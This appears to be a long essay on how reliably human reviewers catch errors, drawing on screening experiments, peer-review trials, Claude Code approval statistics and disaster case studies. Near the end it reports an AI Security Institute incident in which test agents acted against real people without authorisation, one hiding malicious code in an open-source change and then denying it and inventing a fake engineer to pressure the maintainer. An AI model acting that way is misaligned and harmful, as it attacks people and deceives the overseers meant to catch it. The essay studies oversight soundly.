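Fatigue is one possible reason for the decline. Another is the low-prevalence effect, because a tester who has approved 50 harmless prompts has learned to expect a harmless one. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so those who met it late had seen no earlier example to correct that expectation. A break would help a tired reviewer but may not help one who no longer expects errors.

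The decline may also partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester gave only one answer that counted, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw it after 50 other prompts may have been mainly fast clickers, who would have approved the command at the start as well. Placing it at a random minute would not solve this, because fast clickers answer more prompts in the same time. The researchers would have to choose a random prompt number for each tester and make sure that slow testers also reached it.

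The main result also warrants caution. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the test to support making the classifier the default. It gives no false-alarm rate from the test for either the testers or the classifier, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where they lost nothing by approving the deletion of files. Developers may read the prompt more carefully when their own work is at risk. Even so, 13.6% is a very low catch rate for professionals looking at a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous. Repeating the test independently on developers' own projects would show how much of the low rate comes from the setting.

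### Nine errors in a manuscript

People also miss planted errors when they review a colleague's proposal and don't have hundreds more waiting. Scientific journals send manuscripts to peer reviewers, researchers in the same field who usually have days or weeks to comment. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each reviewer received the same three papers during the study. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper.

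The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about two-thirds each time. Rarity can't fully explain these misses, because every paper contained many errors, and neither can automation bias, because no machine had recommended the papers.

One serious flaw is enough for a journal to reject a paper, so a reviewer who finds three out of nine errors may still stop it. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, meaning that the way patients were assigned to treatments favoured one group. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed it, compared with less than 40% of the other reviewers. Some reviewers therefore noticed the flaw but didn't recommend rejection. A payment reviewer can similarly query a changed account number in a note and then approve the payment.

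The trial had randomly assigned the reviewers to a training workshop, a self-taught package or no training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reported its first results. Both trained groups found significantly more major errors than the untrained group after the training, but the benefit had disappeared six months later, according to a summary by the non-profit organisation ASAPbio. Trained reviewers spent no more time on a paper and were more likely to recommend rejection. Because every test paper was faulty, the trial can't show whether they would also have rejected more sound papers. Any test that plants only errors has this serious limitation, which Evans and colleagues avoided by also planting 50 healthy mammograms.

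Cochrane, an organisation that assesses evidence about health care, later reviewed ten studies of training for peer reviewers and concluded that training may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. Schroter and colleagues had similarly concluded that short courses have only a slight effect.

### Planting errors to keep reviewers alert

If people miss errors because they rarely see any, an employer could plant more for them to find. Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and immediately tells screeners if they have found it. Airports use it mainly to train and monitor screeners. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose in airports that adopted the system compared with airports that did not. But governments keep the performance data secret, so outsiders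 can't check how large the benefit is.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea in four experiments with students, who searched for a rare target letter among similar shapes. In the first, 10% of the 250 ordinary displays contained a target. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either spread through the session with a target in every one, or in a single block with a target in half of them. Both methods increased the share of ordinary targets that students found. In two later experiments, planted targets raised that share from 68.0% to 75.6% and from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms were already very rare and did not increase.

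Eye tracking showed that in sessions with planted targets, students looked first at the shapes that resembled the target researchers had planted most often, and they less often missed a target by never looking at it. In displays without a target, they inspected about 16.5 of the 24 shapes whether or not the session contained planted targets.

Planting one kind of error doesn't necessarily help reviewers find other kinds. When students had to look for both a T and an O, and every planted target was a T, they found more of the ordinary Ts but no more of the ordinary Os. In an earlier experiment with simulated luggage, planting one kind of tool helped people find another tool that was rare, but a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun in 1%. An accounts department that plants duplicate invoices can therefore expect its reviewer to find more duplicates, but not more substituted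 bank accounts.

Even without feedback, when students couldn't distinguish planted targets from ordinary ones, planting helped them find the kind of target that appeared most often. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from a change in what people expect. With feedback, students also got somewhat better at finding a target that the researchers had planted less often.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested the remedy more stringently. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a third decides if they disagree. Chen and Howe asked whether the second radiologist's time would be better used reading images with planted cancers. In one arrangement in their laboratory study, two people examined each image, as in Victoria. In the other, one person examined each image first, and the time saved was used for extra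 images that always contained a target, raising the prevalence of targets from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the extra images and got feedback on them. In both arrangements, additional people checked some of the first decisions.

In the first experiment, participants searched for a T on a noisy background. They found more targets with the planted images, but they may also have raised more false alarms, and the evidence that their sensitivity improved was weak. The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Participants again found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity was about the same as with two readers. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

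The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Becker and colleagues compared one person's work with and without planted targets. Chen and Howe replaced a second reader with planted targets, so their participants had to make up for that loss before they could show any gain. The targets also differed in how easy they were to recognise. A student who looks straight at a T has little doubt about what it is, so a better search produces more finds and hardly any false alarms. A blurred disc on a noisy background remains doubtful however long someone looks at it, so people who expect more tumours report more real ones but also raise more false alarms.

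By that reasoning, planted errors should help a payment reviewer who fails to compare the account numbers, because a mismatch is obvious once the reviewer looks at both. They should help much less when the reviewer must judge whether a consultant's fee is too high, because a reviewer who expects more errors will probably just reject more fees. Both papers relied on students or other people without professional training, so this is only a prediction about accounts departments.

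Planting errors on this scale would also take a lot of work. Chen and Howe's extra images raised the prevalence from 4% to 44%. To raise it from 2% to 44%, the accounts department would have to add 300 wrong payments a day to its 400 real ones, which would cut the reviewer's time for each payment from 72 seconds to 41. Adding one planted payment for every five real ones, the ratio Becker and colleagues used, would mean 80 a day and leave 60 seconds for each payment. The firm would also have to invent the errors and make sure that none of the planted payments was actually paid.

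A firm can't use the same planted errors to improve its reviewer's catch rate and to measure how the reviewer would do without them. Improving the catch rate takes many planted errors, because the aim is to make the reviewer expect errors more often. That change in expectations would distort the measurement, so a firm that wants to measure has to plant only a few. Once the firm plants many, the catch rate it measures applies only for as long as the planting continues.

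### What changes in an exception queue

Exception routing raises the share of errors among the items a reviewer sees, without anyone planting errors. In the worked example, that share rises from 2% in the full stream to 14% in the queue, so the reviewer should be more likely to expect an error.

But 14% is still low for these experiments. Peltier and Becker's low-prevalence condition was 10%. Their students scored 40% at that prevalence and 56% when half of the displays had a target, where the score is the share of targets found minus the false-alarm rate. A reviewer who clears mostly sound payments can learn to expect a false alarm, as the testers learned to expect a harmless prompt.

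Higher prevalence alone would not make up for a flagger that misses many errors. Suppose routing raised a reviewer's catch rate from 70% to 88%, as the move from the hospital to the laboratory seemed to do for the radiologists. The flagger would then have to select more than about 80% of the errors (70 ÷ 88, by the break-even condition) for routing to stop more errors than full review. The threshold would be the same for Anthropic's testers if a short queue kept them at their early catch rate of 17% instead of the overall 13.6%. In the worked example, 43% was enough only because the reviewer's catch rate more than doubled, and most of that gain would have to come from opening files and calling suppliers.

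A short queue needs far fewer planted errors. Adding about 24 planted payments a day to the 46 exceptions would raise the prevalence of errors to 44%, whereas the full stream would need 300. The reviewer would still have nearly seven minutes for each payment. For errors that are easy to recognise on inspection, planting errors in an exceptions-only queue looks more promising than either measure alone, although none of these studies tested the combination.

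Errors can be common in a queue overall while some kinds remain extremely rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches for forbidden items by people playing a game. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rare items may have been harder to see, but the result fits the experiment with Ts and Os, in which people's expectations were specific to each target. A reviewer who often sees misplaced decimal points may therefore be prepared for another one, but no better prepared for a substituted bank account that appears once a year.

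A flag can draw a reviewer's attention away from errors unrelated to the reason for the flag. Wolfe describes an experiment in which researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a chest scan and asked 24 radiologists to look for small, round growths in the lungs. Only four reported the gorilla. A reviewer who receives a payment because its amount is unusual may likewise find a good explanation for the amount and approve the payment without checking the account number. The firm can test for this by planting unrelated errors in flagged items.

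If the firm adds planted errors to the queue after flagging, it learns only q, the reviewer's catch rate on flagged cases. To test the whole arrangement, it has to add them to the stream before flagging. Suppose it plants 50 errors there, the flagger selects 40 (s = 80%), and the reviewer stops 28 of those (q = 70%). The arrangement as a whole then stops 56% of the planted errors. If the firm had planted similar errors before it introduced routing, it would also know c, and could check whether s × q is higher. The answer would hold only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, because all three rates leave out frauds that nobody has imagined yet.

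## Operating records: approval rates, override rates and review times

Organisations that use human review as a control usually keep a log of approvals, rejections and delays. These logs cover far more decisions than any experiment, and they record reviewers doing their ordinary work. But unlike a test with planted errors, a log doesn't show which approved proposals were wrong.

### Prompts and plans in Claude Code

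Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may take a particular action, such as running a command. Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of plans. So users are quite willing to refuse when they can understand the proposal and care about the result. A plan describes in ordinary language what the user will get, while a command may be hard to read and is often one of dozens in a day.

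The 39% isn't a catch rate, because a user may reject a good plan after thinking of a better one. Reading the plan carefully also doesn't protect against a harmful command later, because the agent may depart from the plan, and then only a check on its actions can stop it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

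Many users have set up Claude Code to show them fewer permission prompts. One way is to write an allow-rule, which lets it run certain commands without asking. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which run whatever code the agent writes. Allowing an interpreter is nearly as permissive as allowing any command, since a Python script can also delete files. 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts.

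The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that users saw. If users write rules to skip prompts mainly for harmless commands, the remaining prompts are riskier than average, and the 97% is more worrying than it looks. But if the least careful users switch the prompts off, the remaining answers come from more careful users. The approval rate can't show which effect is larger.

### Opposite reviewers with the same approval rate

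Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, although it adds that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A high approval rate fits either explanation. Suppose 30 of 1,000 proposals are wrong. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 30 and a reviewer who rejects 30 at random both approve 97%, but the first catches all 30 wrong proposals, while the second catches an average of 0.9, a catch rate of 3%.

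In general, if p is the prevalence, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate,

rejection rate = p × c + (1 − p) × f

The log contains only the rejection rate. It doesn't show what share of proposals were wrong, what share of those the reviewer caught, or what share of correct proposals the reviewer rejected. If the error rate is known, the catch rate can be at most the rejection rate divided by the error rate. For example, if an audit found that 10% of proposals were wrong, a reviewer who rejected 3% of all proposals could have caught at most 30% of the errors. This limit helps only when errors are more common than rejections. Otherwise, the catch rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

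Dangerous commands are presumably rare. If they made up one prompt in 1,000 and users stopped 13.6% of them, as the paid testers did in Anthropic's experiment, they would account for less than 0.5% of rejections. If users then learned to stop every dangerous command and otherwise behaved as before, the approval rate would fall only from 97% to 96.9%, so it would barely reflect a huge improvement in safety. Override rates, which measure how often people change a machine's recommendation, and counts of dismissed alerts have the same weakness.

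Records of what happened after approval are more useful than approval rates alone. Anthropic had a model grade any harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in which an automated classifier checked the actions.

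This comparison favours the classifier, but Anthropic doesn't report what share of each kind of session its systems flagged. If the systems flagged classifier sessions three times as often, serious harm would be slightly more common in those sessions overall. Users also chose which mode to work in and may have chosen differently for risky tasks.

### Watching instead of approving

People who stop answering an agent's prompts may still supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the study found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of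 turns compared with 5% for new users.

One explanation is that experienced users replace review with monitoring. An approval log would then record less supervision even though these users were supervising more actively. But monitoring can't stop a command that deletes a folder in a fraction of a second, and an interruption may only mean that the user has changed their mind. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which give them more to correct.

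The rise in automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean growing trust either. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default. According to Anthropic's text, reprinted on the blog The Greek Courier (2026), some of the rise may come from users changing this setting to suit their preferences as they got to know the product.

### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traces harm back to its causes. It covers 290 reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026, 205 of them from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw without showing that it caused damage.

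User review was a factor in 105 reports (36%), mostly because users had turned the prompts off. This percentage can't be used as a failure rate for review, because nobody files a report after reading a prompt and stopping a deletion. Where the reports made clear whether users had noticed the damage, 83% had done so immediately, but most cases in which the user never noticed are missing because those users rarely write a report. The cases with unaware victims came from security researchers.

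The reports are better evidence of what reviewers had to work with. In one, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the new word. The script changed only one line, but the user had to work that out from the code. The prompt also had an option to skip future approvals for the editing command, although the same command could later change a different file.

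A command's harmful effect may not be visible in its text, as with the setup script mentioned earlier. For example, an ordinary build command can run a package that an attacker has altered to secretly read the user's login key.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has seen which files they affect. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the system asks the user for permission before the agent opens sensitive files. In eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user to accept or reject. Those changes had looked to the agent like part of the task, so a user might well have accepted them too.

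### A company that doubled its output

The company that He and colleagues followed has a much fuller record, covering both the reviews and what happened to the code afterwards. By April 2026, active developers were submitting an average of 44.3 pull requests each a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. About 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold.

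| Share of pull requests | Earlier | At the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged into the program | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, so roughly nine times as many went without human review. Reviewers as a group wrote comments on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but on a much smaller share of the total.

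He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more of them, or developers may have abandoned more because AI had made them easier to produce. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests.

These figures could mean that review remained effective. AI tools may have caught the errors that people used to find, leaving people to comment on what mattered. After He and colleagues controlled for the author, the month and the size of the change, AI-written pull requests were no less likely than others to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. If many more faulty changes had passed review, reverts should have become more common.

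But review could also have become less thorough without anyone noticing. People revert a change only after someone finds a fault, which becomes less likely as fewer people read the code. Some faults take longer than a few months to appear, and others make a program harder to maintain without ever prompting a revert. He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes that the same author submitted soon after a change. Such fixes, including unrelated ones, followed about 45% of pull requests within a week, so this measure could easily miss a moderate rise in errors.

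Human review might also have caught few serious errors even before AI arrived, in which case reducing it would have made little difference to reverts. The stable revert figures would then be poor evidence that the company's review control worked. He and his colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. Their data clearly show that people reviewed a smaller share of the code, but not how many errors this let through.

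Open-source projects have seen a similar change, with less effect on the share of code that people review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined merged pull requests at 224 organisations that work on AI. When accounts that submit very large numbers of pull requests are excluded, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use in both early 2024 and the first half of 2026. But the number of human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 46% of the early-2024 level for these pull requests, and to 36% for those with detected AI use.

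A project that tracked only whether somebody had reviewed each change would have missed this fall in comments per line. However, the fall doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers read less carefully. Regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code, so comments per line would have fallen by roughly this much if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before. AI-written code may also use more lines to do the same job, or have fewer small faults to mention. Bodkin and colleagues say the fall suggests reduced attention, and the figures don't support a stronger conclusion.

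### Hours in the queue

Most records of review time measure how long a proposal waited rather than how long anyone spent reading it. In He and colleagues' study of one company, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others from the first human review to the final decision, after adjustment for author, month and size. Part of that time could be careful reading, but a reviewer who comments on Friday and approves the change on Monday adds three days to the record with perhaps ten minutes of work.

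Comparisons of waiting times also depend on which changes they include. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents studied merged faster on average than those written by people, the opposite of He and colleagues' result. One likely reason is that people give agents simpler tasks, which the study suggests as the reason Codex's pull requests merged especially quickly. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, which removes some of the differences between tasks.

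Even within one company, an overall figure can mislead. He and colleagues tracked the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished. It peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests that received a written comment from a person, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure fell because fewer changes went through that kind of review.

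### Measures worth logging

Review time is more informative when a firm compares it with the work the check requires. In the accounts department, opening the purchase order, the delivery note and the supplier's file takes 60 seconds, so a reviewer who approves a payment after eight seconds has not made the full check. An approval after 72 seconds is only weak evidence of a full check, because the reviewer could have spent the time answering an email. For code, the firm can compare review time with the number of lines changed, but length is a poor guide for commands because a short command can run a long script.

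Bodkin and colleagues propose using transcripts of people's sessions with an agent to measure how often and how long they inspect its work. They warn that neither a stable measure nor a changing one proves whether people understand the work. Auditors can use such measures to decide where to look, but if a firm rewards reviewers for long reading times, they may leave the screen open without reading.

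A firm can also estimate the reviewer's catch rate by comparing rejections with errors it confirms later. Suppose the reviewer handles 8,000 payments in a month, of which 160 are wrong, and rejects 400, including 80 of the wrong ones. Over the following months, the firm learns from suppliers' complaints that 40 of the approved payments were wrong. It would then calculate a catch rate of 80 out of 120, or 67%. The true rate is 80 out of 160, or 50%, because the reviewer also approved 40 wrong payments that nobody discovered.

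To correct for this, the firm can audit a random sample of the 7,600 approved payments. If an auditor checks 200 and finds two wrong, the best estimate is that the reviewer approved 76 wrong payments and caught 51% of all the wrong ones. But with only two errors in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 23% to 90%. Narrowing it to about 40% to 62% would take around 2,000 audits, or about a year's work for one person at an hour per audit.

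A firm can also estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by having two of them check the same proposals independently and comparing their correct rejections. This overlap is much more informative than the overall agreement rate, because two people who each approve 97% of proposals at random will agree on 94% of them. Suppose that, out of 1,000 proposals, one reviewer stops 18 wrong ones and the other stops 20, with 12 in common. The first reviewer caught 12 of the 20 errors that the second found, or 60%. If the first reviewer caught the same share of all the errors, there were 30 in total (18 ÷ 0.6), and four got past both reviewers.

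This calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that when one reviewer finds an error, the other is no more likely to find it. If there are ten more errors that neither reviewer could recognise, such as payments supported by perfect forgeries, the estimate is still 30 but the true number is 40, and the first reviewer's catch rate is 45% rather than 60%.

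## Case reports: reviews that failed and one that held

Official reports on disasters are useful for studying how time pressure and incomplete evidence together affect a decision, because investigators can follow a single decision hour by hour. A log may record that a reviewer approved a proposal after eight seconds, but investigators can also find out what the reviewer knew and who was waiting for the answer by collecting documents and questioning the people involved.

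### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to stop hot gas from escaping through a joint in one of the booster rockets. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs how Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, first advised against the launch and then recommended it.

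NASA required a formal review before every launch. Each contractor certified in writing that its part of the shuttle was ready, and managers at three higher levels then had to agree. Normally the contractor had to show that it was safe to fly.

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that temperatures at the launch site in Florida would fall well below freezing overnight. They had about six hours to prepare a case for delay. Bob Lund, the company's head of engineering, recalled "making charts in real time" and sending them to NASA as they were ready. Some were handwritten, and some had not arrived when the main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time.

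Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that cold made the O-rings stiffer and slower to seal the joint. Lund recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was 26°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" at the recommendation but said he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, argued that the data did not change the existing reasons for considering the joint safe.

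Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they felt nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, a senior manager asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and at about 11 p.m. the company recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

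During the evening, the question had changed from whether the shuttle was ready to whether Thiokol could prove it was not. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified. Inconclusive data would normally have stopped the launch, but now it could go ahead. In signal detection terms, the threshold for rejecting the launch had risen, though the evidence had not changed. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, observed that the engineers could never have proved that all the seals would fail, since five of them held.

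More time alone might not have saved the crew. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at NASA's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The managers who took part disputed some of this. Hardy said the discussion was full and nobody was prevented from speaking, and Thiokol's senior manager said NASA's remarks had made little difference to his thinking.

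### Flights that were missing from the charts

When someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how well cold O-rings spring back into shape, and no one could produce it in one evening. But NASA and Thiokol already had other evidence in the record of earlier launches.

The charts covered only flights with O-ring damage. Boisjoly pointed to the coldest launch, at 53°F, after which he had found a large amount of black soot behind the first seal. Someone replied that a launch at 75°F had also left soot there. Among these flights alone, temperature seemed to make little difference.

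The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley included the flights without O-ring damage in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). In their data on 23 earlier launches, all four with a joint temperature below 65°F had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest would be one in 253. They estimated that a launch at 31°F, the temperature when Challenger took off, had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

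The 13% is uncertain because it extends the pattern to a temperature 22 degrees below that of any earlier launch. The pattern can be seen without advanced statistics, in a list of launch temperatures with a mark beside each damaged flight. But somebody had to realise that the undamaged flights mattered, and then collect their temperatures in one afternoon. Instead, the participants argued about the flights they were shown, much as people in the fault-tree experiment judged the branches they could see. The deadline made it harder to collect the missing data, and without it the engineers couldn't meet NASA's demand for proof.

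### Officials who saw only the exceptions

The two highest officials in the launch process, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, relied on managers below them to report serious problems. This was a form of exception routing in which people did the flagging, and it failed several times with O-ring problems.

In July 1985, after an O-ring problem, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger, and neither Moore nor Aldrich knew of the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy's project also didn't classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it sent no anomaly reports to Aldrich's office. The Rogers Commission found that as the problems grew, NASA minimised them in briefings to management.

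At about 11:30 p.m. the night before the launch, Mulloy told Aldrich by telephone that bad weather might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. He didn't mention the argument about the O-rings. Mulloy testified that the matter had been resolved at his level and that no launch rule had been violated, but there was no rule about the temperature of the joints.

A flagger built on existing rules can easily miss a danger that no rule covers. The people deciding which issues to escalate had already accepted the risk themselves, so they were poorly placed to recognise it as an exception. Gene Thomas, the launch director, said that he would not have launched if he had known. More time for each issue would not have helped him, because this one never reached him.

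### A model that halved the measured risk

JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. The losses arose in its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's excess cash. Earlier that year, the office had begun using a new model of *value-at-risk*, an estimate of how much its investments were likely to lose.

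In this case, the proposal was to put the model into use, and much of the evidence came from the people who wanted it. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)* quotes US Senate investigators as saying that the man who developed the model, at the request of the portfolio's manager, also operated it. The model contained untested components, and someone had to upload trading data by hand every day.

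The trading office was under pressure to minimise its reported risk, according to Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere*. In January 2013, the bank's task force reported some evidence that this pressure led the model's reviewers to speed up their work, and added that they may have become more willing to overlook operational flaws. The office also lacked the data for a thorough *back-test*, which compares a model's estimates for past days with the gains and losses that followed.

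The old model was the reviewers' one useful source of independent evidence. The task force found that the reviewers had seen no need to compare the two models' results because the new model was more sophisticated. The new model halved the calculated risk overnight. An unexplained change of that size should have prompted questions, but it was also the result the office wanted.

In early May 2012, the bank found errors in how it had implemented the model and went back to the old one, according to its *CIO Task Force Update*, published that year. One spreadsheet formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved the result. A reviewer could have found this error by working through one example by hand.

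The risk managers' weak authority may have mattered as much as haste. CFO, a finance magazine, reports that the task force found some risk managers did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge the office. The office's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up the positions that later lost money.

It is also unclear how much of the loss a better review would have prevented. Senate investigators found that another of the bank's risk models had indicated possible losses of $6.3 billion, which proved correct. So the bank already had one warning, and a second might not have changed what the traders did.

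### Michigan's accusations of fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer program to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. The program decided some cases by itself and referred others to an investigator. The state later re-examined the fraud penalties that people had not appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

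| How the agency made the fraud finding | Cases re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 reversals in total, or 70%, the figure in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The better-known 93% in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

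The table can't establish that investigators prevented about half of the errors, although it seems to show this. The agency didn't refer cases at random, so the program may have been right more often in the referred cases. The review also covered only people who had received a penalty, so it left out any accusations that investigators had dismissed.

Because of these omissions, the investigators' catch rate could be almost anything. Suppose 85% of the accusations they received were wrong and they upheld every sound one. They would have had to dismiss 86% of the wrong ones to reduce the wrong share of upheld accusations to 44%. But if only 44% of the accusations they received were wrong, they could have dismissed none and produced the same table. Either way, referral to an investigator failed to stop about 9,900 findings that the state later reversed.

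An interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter. Someone who earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, and so to have been working while claiming to be unemployed.

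An investigator who followed the agency's practice would have repeated the program's mistake, however long the check took. Avoiding it required weekly wages from the employer, and the agency found that employers often didn't cooperate. In another 15% of reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, and in 7.5% the information had arrived after the decision. Waiting longer or making more calls could have helped in these cases. The agency found in only 5% of reversals that it had never overpaid the person, and an investigator might have caught that error by reading the file more carefully.

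Because of a fault in importing data, the program also often lacked information it needed when it accused people, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. An investigator working from the same records would have lacked the same information. The agency does not report how long investigators had for each case, so the Michigan case is better evidence about missing data than about time pressure.

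Some people whose fraud findings were reversed may still have done something wrong. The agency reversed any finding that relied on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so it would also have reversed the finding against a fraudulent claimant whose employer never replied. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. This description favours the agency, but even if it is right, the fraud penalties in those cases were wrong.

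### The malicious code that didn't get in

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave AI agents a computer security challenge and access to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in ten of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent hid malicious code in a change it proposed to a real open-source program. The program's *maintainer*, who decides which changes to accept, rejected the change.

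According to Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, the public warning about the malicious code came from Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. He noticed the code while looking for projects that would help him find an internship. The agent denied the accusation and created a fictitious engineer, who agreed that the code was harmless and pressed the maintainer to accept it.

Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which confirmed his suspicion, and he stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons". AISI also reports that a member of the public opened the suspect code in an isolated environment.

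Demir worked under better conditions than Thiokol's engineers. The complete code was public, so he could examine it without relying on the agent's description. He had no queue of other changes to approve, and no launch was waiting for his answer. His objection stayed on a page the maintainer could read, whereas Boisjoly and Thompson made their last objections while the line to NASA was muted. The maintainer could also refuse without offending a major customer.

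But the case doesn't prove that a maintainer working alone would have stopped the code. Nobody knows what would have happened if Demir had spent that week applying for internships instead. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. AISI is therefore tightening its controls on internet access and introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

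AISI cautions against generalising too far from the incident. AISI had switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. The case shows that people can withstand a deceptive AI agent that argues back, but one success isn't enough to establish how often they do.

### Reviews that nobody investigates

The maintainer's refusal became widely known only because AISI noticed unusual network traffic and went through its agents' records. Otherwise, the only trace would have been a rejected change and an argument between strangers. Most successful reviews leave even less evidence. If Thiokol's managers had kept to Lund's advice, NASA would have delayed the launch, and some people there might still think the engineers had raised a false alarm.

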